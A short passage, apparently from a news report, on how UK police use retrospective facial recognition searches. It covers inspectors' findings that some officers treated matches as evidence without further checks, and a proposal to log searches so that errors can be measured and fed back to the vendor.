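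Other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time, can expose a false match even when the faces look identical. But police don't always look for it. The inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is the search of stored photos). Some also acted on possible matches without enough further checks. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

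CaraComp reports that police don't always log their use of the system. If forces recorded each search, the reviewer's decision and whether the match was correct, they could measure how often reviewers catch errors and send confirmed failures to the vendor for its next round of retraining.
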